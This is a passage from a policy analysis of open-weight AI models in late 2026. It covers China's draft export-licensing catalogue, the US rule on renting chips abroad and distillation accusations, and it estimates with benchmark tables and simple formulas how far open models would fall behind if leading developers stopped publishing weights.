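Other entries in the draft depend on a model's training data. Companies could not export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and would need a licence for one trained on "important data", such as information that could endanger economic or public safety if it leaked. The Straits Times describes the important-data test and the size test as a single condition, under which a three-trillion-parameter model trained on ordinary data would not need a licence. The law firms Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list the tests separately and are probably right. Their reading also fits the Associated Press's account in KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

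### How the draft treats different ways of selling a model

A company can offer the same model to foreign users in several ways. The table combines the ministry's statement, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), with Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis of it. It applies to a model that passes one of the tests above.

| How foreign users get the model | Treatment under the draft |
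|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | no licence for the model |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | no licence for the model |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | export, with an automatic licence possible |
| By receiving the weights under a private contract | export, with an ordinary licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | export, with an automatic licence promised |
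| By downloading weights that are already public | outside the controls |

The ministry reasons that API users get a model's answers but not the technology that produces them. It promises that companies will be able to make open releases almost as soon as they declare them. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* describes this in English as allowing exports "to proceed upon registration".

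Even an automatic licence would give Beijing advance notice of each large release, which it now lacks. Officials could also end automatic approval for one company or one kind of model much faster than they could write a new law. Nobody can recall published weights, so an export rule can stop a model from spreading only before its first release.

The draft is most likely to stop a release because of hacking ability. Akin explains that automatic licences would be available only for restricted technologies. Companies couldn't get any licence for prohibited ones, which include AI that can write and disguise malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure or core government systems. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson connect this proposal with decisions by Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot to weaken their models' offensive cyber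 skills. Webster had already argued in August that a cyber threat to China's own interests could turn officials against open weights. He thought dissidents were less likely to have that effect, because the government already watches what people do online and would notice anyone using a model to organize a movement.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published after that date, still calls the changes proposals, and no final catalogue seems to have appeared by early December. After comments closed, the ministries took about eleven months to finish the 2023 revision and about five and a half to finish the 2025 one. A similar pace would put the final version between May and October 2027. Until then companies only have to register, so a developer with a model above two trillion parameters has a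 reason to publish it before the catalogue is final.

### American support and suspicion

The US government generally supports open models but distrusts Chinese ones. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become standards worldwide, but left release decisions to developers. On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, 25 companies signed the letter that asked the government not to restrict open models unduly. Zuckerberg made a similar request in August.

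The US government has so far restricted closed American models more than open ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The government later lifted the restriction. The order treated using a model through an API as an export, which China's draft avoids doing. It probably made open weights more attractive to foreign customers, because no government can switch off a copy they already have.

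In November the Commerce Department formally repealed a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of the largest models, according to The National Law Review (2026). The control never applied to published weights, so the repeal helps open developers less than it might seem.

Accusations of distillation have given American officials a reason to act against Chinese developers. A US official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, though the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any model improved. OpenAI has also accused people associated with Moonshot of distillation, according to Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot told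 a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from its own changes to the architecture. Both accounts could be partly true, because a more efficient architecture and good training examples from another company's model would each help.

Chinese developers also face possible US sanctions, and the effect would depend on the type. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, which limits what American companies may export to it. Z.ai kept publishing models, and according to The Straits Times it offers them through American clouds. A financial sanction that barred Americans from paying a company would hurt Moonshot more, since it wants a share of what American clouds earn from K3. American users who already had the weights could keep using the model, but Moonshot would lose money it needs for the next one.

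Bans on using Chinese models would mostly affect who benefits from them. In January 2025 Texas barred DeepSeek's app from government devices, but companies could still run the weights themselves. The proposal from two House committee chairs would go further by covering federal contractors such as Amazon and Microsoft, which might have to stop hosting Chinese models for anyone, depending on the wording. The best open model in the world would be as strong as before, but the affected companies would have to use the best American or European one, which would give Meta, Reflection and Mistral a stronger reason to publish their models' weights.

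The US government spends very little on open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million over five years to the Allen Institute for AI for fully open models, and Nvidia added $77 million. The government's share is $15 million a year, about half the $28 million estimated earlier for one stage of training Reflection's Beam. That is enough to support useful research models, but not to keep one close to the strongest open models.

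Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires a company to get permission before it publishes weights. The EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk, which disqualifies the model from the Act's open-source exemption. The largest Chinese models exceed that threshold. The European Commission's guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict commercial use or charge large users, which probably excludes Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open. Their developers have to assess risks and report serious incidents, but they are still allowed to publish the weights.

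### The rule on renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can't freely buy Nvidia's best processors, so some rent them in other countries. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement that the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk cited in an interview with the Hindustan Times. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a rule to restrict such rentals.

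A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, or TPP. To calculate a chip's TPP, officials multiply its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the limit corresponds to

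$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

H100s. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) gives the rounder figure of 750.

This is a tight limit for anyone who trains large models. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would perform about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. A training run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about the largest in China so far, would take them just over two years. A company could rent several separate clusters below the limit for experiments or for serving customers, but it couldn't combine them for one large training run, because officials count linked data centres together.

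Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Centres run by American companies are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule does exempt systems that only recommend products or content, so ByteDance could still rent chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a chatbot. Separately, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's parent company is American and the supplier files monthly reports.

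The rule may not last in this form. WilmerHale doubts the Commerce Department has the legal authority for all of it. The department used to tell companies that selling computing power was not an export, and Congress hasn't passed a bill the department backed to give itself this authority. Fedasiuk welcomes the rule but expects its effect to depend on enforcement. He also thinks Jensen Huang's troubles at Nvidia made officials more willing to act, and Huang has since returned.

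Still, the rule has already changed some companies' plans. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 could then be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for processors in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. According to GSMinfo, it also gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 in November but now may not finish it until 2027. The rule can't explain the whole delay, because Z.ai was already late when it took effect. One of Reuters' sources blamed part of the delay on American laboratories' better defences against distillation.

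None of this stops a Chinese company from publishing a model once it has one. In the formula for how far open models lag, $L = \min_i (c_i + d_i)$, the rule raises the capability lag $c_i$ but not the release delay $d_i$. Suppose Moonshot released a new Kimi every twelve months instead of every six, and each still came equally close to the best closed model on the day of its release. Its newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three, so Kimi users would be another three months behind, or about 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. Another developer could close some of that gap if it had enough chips.

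The shortage might even encourage open releases, because it keeps down $s$, the share of income that a company loses by publishing. American chip controls may therefore make Chinese models weaker but more likely to be open.

### What would show where the rules are leading

Some people think Beijing is preparing to close its best models. Officials discussed restricting foreign access in July, and the draft catalogue would give them a legal way to do it. In early November, China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets. The best evidence for this view would be a company that registered an open release and then had to cancel it or wait for months because officials objected. A final catalogue without automatic licences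 for open source would be nearly as strong evidence. Another company keeping its flagship model closed would be much weaker evidence, because it could have done so for commercial reasons.

Events since October fit better with companies continuing to publish under official supervision. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days, Moonshot published a strong model soon afterwards, and nobody has reported a refusal. But none of these releases is known to have put a company in conflict with the ministry. GLM-5.5 should be a more demanding test, since it would be Z.ai's first model above two trillion parameters. If Z.ai publishes the weights about two weeks after launching the model, as it did with GLM-5.3, supervision will have affected users very little. A chip shortage could delay the launch itself, so the sign of obstruction would be a long gap between the launch and the release of the weights.

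The rules could also push Chinese companies to sell their largest models abroad mainly through APIs. A company would need a licence to deliver the weights privately but not to offer the model through an API, and it might not want to rely on a promise that open releases will be licensed automatically. Jincheng Tongda & Neal already advise companies to consider licensing when they design products. Alibaba keeps its flagship closed and releases small open models, which fits this pattern, but commercial motives could explain that too. The rules would be a more likely explanation if companies published models just below two trillion parameters and withheld similar ones just above it, or if new Chinese flagships clustered at 1.9 trillion.

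American policy makes it harder for Chinese companies to sell API access to foreign customers. They need chips to run their models, but they have too few at home and now often need an American licence to rent many abroad. If a Chinese developer publishes the weights, Amazon can run the model for American customers on Amazon's own chips. That probably doesn't count as providing computing power to a Chinese company, although a revenue-sharing deal might make this less clear. Moonshot may therefore find it easier to collect a share of Amazon's sales than to run a large API service overseas.

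## What would remain if leading developers stopped releasing

In late November 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led every other open-weight model by at least 11 points on Artificial Analysis's index. The seven models behind it were within nine points of one another. These scores come from version 5.0.1 of the index, as Artificial Analysis showed it on 22 November:

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights published | Total parameters | Score |
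|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | early November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | China | November 2026 | 774 billion | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | October 2026 (this version) | 552 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | late August 2026 | 753 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | US | by November 2026 | 594 billion | 31 |
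| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | September 2026 | 1 trillion | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI (Ant Group) | China | October 2026 (this version) | 560 billion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | 29 October 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 26 |
| K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | UAE | by November 2026 | 375 billion | 18 |
| Beam | Reflection | US | 16 October 2026 | 501 billion | 18 |

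The list leaves out Meta's Muse Spark Open. Lambert placed it near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 on an earlier version of the index. If that order carried over, it would be at about 31 or 32 here. Meta claims its model rivals the leading Chinese models, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026), but The Indian Express reports that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all beat it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Amazon's Ergo and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 came out too late for the list.

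Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable, so Raschka (2026) records the index version and date with every score in his gallery of model designs. He also points out that the tests are mostly in English. In version 5, tests with private questions or answers make up 60% of the total. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the gap between the best open model and the best closed one widened from 3 points to 12 with the new version.

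### Four withdrawals

Suppose some of these developers had kept their current models closed. The best remaining open model would then have been:

| Who withholds | Best model left | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Hy4 | 35 | 11 |
| Moonshot and Tencent | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 13 |
| Every Chinese developer | Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 15 |
| Anyone with a model above two trillion parameters | Hy4 | 35 | 11 |

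On these figures, losing Moonshot alone would weaken open-weight models almost three quarters as much as losing every developer in China, which is unusual. The next table repeats the calculation for earlier dates. The scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) for April, a June update from Artificial Analysis (2026), Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) for July, and figures that Xiaomi cited for September. The rows use different versions of the index, so only scores within a row are comparable.

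| Date in 2026 | Best open models from three developers | Loss without the leader | Loss without the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Kimi K2.6 54, MiMo-V2.5-Pro 54, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52 | 0 | 2 |
| Mid-June, before GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 44, MiniMax M3 44, Kimi K2.6 43 | 0 | 1 |
| 17 July | Kimi K3 57, GLM-5.2 51, the next between 44 and 50 | 6 | 7 to 13 |
| Late September | MiMo-V2.6-Pro 46.3, GLM-5.3 45, Kimi K3 44 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
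| 22 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro 46, Hy4 35, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 33 | 11 | 13 |

In spring two developers were tied for the lead, so the best open-weight model would have been just as strong if either had stopped releasing. Kimi K3 led by six points when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, but Z.ai had published the slightly stronger GLM-5.3 by the end of August.

For most of the year, the top score among open models would have fallen much further if every Chinese developer had stopped releasing than if a single firm had. In mid-October the best open model was Xiaomi's MiMo, which scored 46.3 on the index version then in use. The best Western one, Muse Spark Open, probably scored about 39. The top score would therefore have dropped by about 7 points without the Chinese developers' models, compared with 1.3 points without Xiaomi's alone.

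Which risk is larger also depends on how likely each exit is. On the October scores, a Chinese exit was the larger risk if it was at least 18% as likely as an exit by Xiaomi alone. On the November scores, it had to be at least 73% as likely as an exit by Moonshot alone. The October figures are probably the better guide because one firm's lead usually lasts only a month or two.

Moonshot's November lead also depends on the test. *大規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(>150B)*, Artificial Analysis' ranking of large open models, uses a second measure called the Progress Index, which estimates general ability from all the company's tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 341 and Hy4 scores 327. All twelve entries listed are Chinese, and the lowest scores 318, so the best Western model presumably scores no higher. Without Moonshot's models, the top score would fall by 14 points, and without any Chinese models it would fall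 by at least 23.

On other tests, Moonshot's Kimi models have little or no lead. On FrontierCode 2.0, which grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to their code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5% (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*). On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Moonshot's best model is six points ahead of GLM-5.3, according to IT之家. That lead amounts to winning about 51% of the votes between the two. Tencent's Hy4 came first in a blind test judged by 213 finance professionals (PYMNTS, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*), so losing Kimi might make little difference to a bank.

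The size limit in the last scenario causes an 11-point loss only because Kimi K3.1 Pro is the one listed model above two trillion parameters. That model may not need to be so large. K3 was much weaker with the same 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's open Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion, scores below DeepSeek's much smaller one on the Progress Index. Moonshot could perhaps keep a good part of its lead with a 1.9-trillion-parameter model. But the limit would affect more companies later. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Z.ai and the delivery company Meituan to pass two trillion. If they all did, the loss would be nearly as large as from a Chinese exit.

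Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed is a real example of what open models lose when a developer withholds a release. In Arena's ranking for front-end development (building the part of a website that users see), Qwen4-Max scores 1,751, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scores 1,683. With that gap, voters would be expected to prefer Qwen4-Max about 60% of the time. Releasing it openly would have raised the top open score on this test by 68 points, far more than Moonshot's lead over the next open developer. On other tests, a release may have made no difference.

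### How the loss grows

If Moonshot announced tomorrow that it would never publish another model, everyone could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Users would lose only the improvements that Moonshot would have published later, so the withdrawal scenarios overstate what users would lose on the first day.

Let $v$ be the number of points by which the leading open developer would have improved each month. Let $g$ be the gap between it and the best developer that keeps publishing, and $u$ the monthly improvement of that second developer. After $t$ months users have either the frozen model or the second developer's newest one, whichever is better. Compared with a world in which nobody stopped, they have lost

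$$\min\big(vt,\; g + (v-u)\,t\big)$$

points. At first the loss grows by $v$ a month. Once the second developer passes the frozen model, the loss stays at $g$, provided that the second developer keeps up the old pace.

On Epoch's Capabilities Index, the closed frontier rises by 14 to 15 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. Assuming the leading open developers would have matched that pace, a typical $g$ for one firm might be 1.2 points, since GLM-5.3 caught up with Kimi K3 in about a month. Western open models seem to be three or four months behind Chinese ones. Muse Spark Open came out four months after GLM-5.2 and is only somewhat stronger. In November, Inkling 2 Small was a point below GLM-5.3, which was then about three months old. At the same pace, a lag of 3.5 months makes $g$ for a Chinese exit about 4.2 points.

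| Points lost on Epoch's index after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm stops | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Every Chinese developer stops | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| The same, and the others slow down by a quarter | 3.6 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Everyone stops | 3.6 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 28.8 |

If progress slowed by a quarter, the slowdown would matter more after two years than the original gap. How fast Western developers could progress without Chinese models to learn from is therefore more important than how far behind they are today. These losses would add to open models' existing lag of about four months behind closed models. If every developer stopped releasing open models for a year, that lag would grow to about 16 months.

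Actual progress comes in jumps. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 of the index with 58 points in late October. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, presumably on the same version. Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed at 46, so its gap to the leader grew from 12 points to 19 in about three weeks. Epoch AI finds that since GPT-4, no model has led its own index for much longer than three months, so users of a frozen open model would see a new best closed model several times a year.

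Moonshot's lead may be longer than the one month assumed for a typical firm, in which case its exit would set open-weight models back further than the first row shows. The lead may also have ended already. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 is as good as models three or four times its size, a range that includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is 3.7 times as large.

### What fine-tuning can recover

Users needn't leave a frozen model as it is. They can train it further, and Lambert sees an industry forming around this work.

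Developers' own updates suggest that further training can improve existing models a lot. Artificial Analysis scored the 31 July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash 10 points higher than its predecessor. TechNode describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as K3 with more reinforcement learning on coding, 3D creation, financial research and long agent tasks. K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best closed model on version 4.3 of the index, so it probably scored about 55, against 44 for K3. Most of that gain must have come from more training rather than a larger network.

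Outsiders would struggle to repeat this. Moonshot publishes the weights without its practice tasks, the programs that grade them or its record of what didn't work. Outsiders also lack the computing power. A company that spends $50,000 on fine-tuning gets 12,500 processor-hours at $4 each, less than 0.2% of what Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning.

A small budget is enough for narrow jobs. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) notes that businesses often need a model to perform simple steps in a larger process, and that open models, especially Qwen, do this well. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that his company relied heavily on Qwen because it was fast, cheap and good enough. A frozen model that sorts customer messages correctly will still do so in 2028, and fine-tuning can adapt it to new categories or a company's vocabulary.

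Fine-tuning is much worse at replacing pre-training. A frozen model has not been trained on anything written after its training data was collected. A search tool can supply missing facts one at a time, but that is a poor substitute for training on thousands of examples of a new programming language. Outsiders also can't change the architecture cheaply, so the model costs about as much to run on a given machine as it did at release, while newer closed models become more efficient.

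Each improvement also gives only a one-time gain. If outsiders raised a frozen model by 5 points on Epoch's index, they would make up for about four months without new releases. After that they would need another idea. Closed laboratories could apply the same ideas to newer and better base models. Outsiders could keep distilling from those closed models, but only as long as the laboratories failed to stop them.

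### Whether suppliers would stop together

If the many Chinese developers decide independently, it is very unlikely that all of them would stop. Suppose there are five, and each has a 20% chance of ending its open releases in a given year. The probability that all five stop that year is then $0.2^5$, about one in 3,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that stops all five developers at once, and that otherwise each has an 11% chance of stopping for its own reasons. Each developer still has a 20% chance of stopping overall.

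| Chance in one year that | Independent decisions | A common cause is possible |
|---|---|---|
| a given developer stops | 20% | 20% |
| at least one stops | 67% | 50% |
| all five stop | 0.03% | 10% |

The common cause makes a joint exit about 300 times as likely. It also means that fewer firms drop out on their own in ordinary years, so a few years of steady releases from every developer would be weak evidence that a joint exit won't happen.

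These probabilities are invented. Lambert's forecast that fewer companies will publish models near the frontier gives only a direction, and would be hard to turn into a number without specifying the companies, models and date. It would be easier to forecast and check, for example, whether Moonshot will publish its next flagship model within 60 days of launching it.

The Chinese government could be a common cause of this kind. Six of the eight strongest models in the November list come from companies it can regulate, and a single decision about export licences would affect all of them. Until the proposed rules are final, though, they may lead some developers to release models sooner.

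Chips are another shared weakness, though a shortage is more likely to slow developers down than to make them close their models. TechNode reported in early November that Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under American pressure. If the report is right, Tencent, which develops the second-best open model, has the same problem as Moonshot. Developers could use Chinese processors instead. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei's chips, and Huawei has announced that its systems can run Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if every developer moved to Huawei, they would all depend on one supplier instead of several, and a production problem there would delay all of them.

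Distillation links developers in a similar way. To the extent that Chinese developers are distilling Anthropic's models, as Anthropic suspects, better defences against distillation at Anthropic and OpenAI would slow several of them at about the same time.

Developers also do less research themselves because they read one another's publications, so if DeepSeek stopped explaining its methods, Moonshot and Xiaomi would slow down too. Western developers also depend on Chinese work. Thinking Machines, which makes the best Western model in the list, relied on Chinese models to begin its reinforcement learning. Its model, Inkling, scored 31 while Chinese companies were publishing, and the next version might be weaker if they stopped. The slowdown of a quarter assumed earlier therefore doesn't seem too large.

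When one company stops releasing open weights for commercial reasons, the remaining companies have more reason to release theirs. Chinese developers are therefore unlikely to stop together for commercial reasons alone, unless nearly all of them have a lot of income to protect at the same time. A government order could stop them regardless of their income.

### Who could take over

Understanding AI's writer spoke to several people whose employers had already ruled out Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. The best open models available to these users scored 31 or 32 in November. If Chinese developers stopped releasing models, these users would not be affected until Western developers began to slow down.

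In December 2025 Understanding AI found that no American or French open model was as good as the best Chinese ones. That was still true a year later, but Inkling 2 Small is within four points of Hy4, and Lambert has heard rumours that other strong American models are coming.

If Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models, the open frontier would depend mainly on Thinking Machines and Meta. If one of those two also stopped, the other could replace it almost exactly. If both did, the best remaining model in the list would be Mistral Large 4, with a score of 26. By Raschka's calculation, it scores 40.6 for office work but only 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, so programmers would lose more than the overall score suggests. The next-best score after Mistral's is 18. Nvidia has the money to do better, but its best model in Artificial Analysis's comparison scores only 14.

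Publicly funded laboratories might be the safest replacement, since they don't have income from models to protect. One example of what they can do is K2 Horizon, from an institute at a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi. It scores 18, which is respectable for a university and equal to Reflection's Beam, but 28 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The Allen Institute for AI receives about $30 million a year from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia. A training run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, about the largest in China by October 2026, would take roughly 14 million processor-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. At $4 an hour, the run would cost $56 million, nearly two years of that funding, before paying for staff or experiments.

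The Allen Institute for AI could still be very useful if leading developers stopped releasing their models, because other laboratories can repeat the training of its OLMo models and improve on it. Its published training methods wouldn't make the best open-weight models stronger by themselves, but they would reduce how much the remaining developers slowed down when the Chinese companies stopped sharing their methods.

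Pooling resources would solve part of the funding problem. In July 2026 a group of technology companies asked policymakers to invest in shared training infrastructure, give startups more access to computing power and protect legitimate distillation, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, from DeepLearning.AI. The final training run needn't be the main obstacle, because about 6,400 H100s could finish it in three months and several governments could lend that many. But the members of a pool would also have to pay for research. If the final run were a fifth of the total cost, each generation of models would cost about $280 million, or $28 million for each of ten members, about once a year.

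A pool also takes time to set up, because its members have to hire people, secure processors and agree on what to train. If setup took a year and every other developer had stopped releasing open weights, the closed frontier would have moved about 14 points further ahead before the pool's first training run began.
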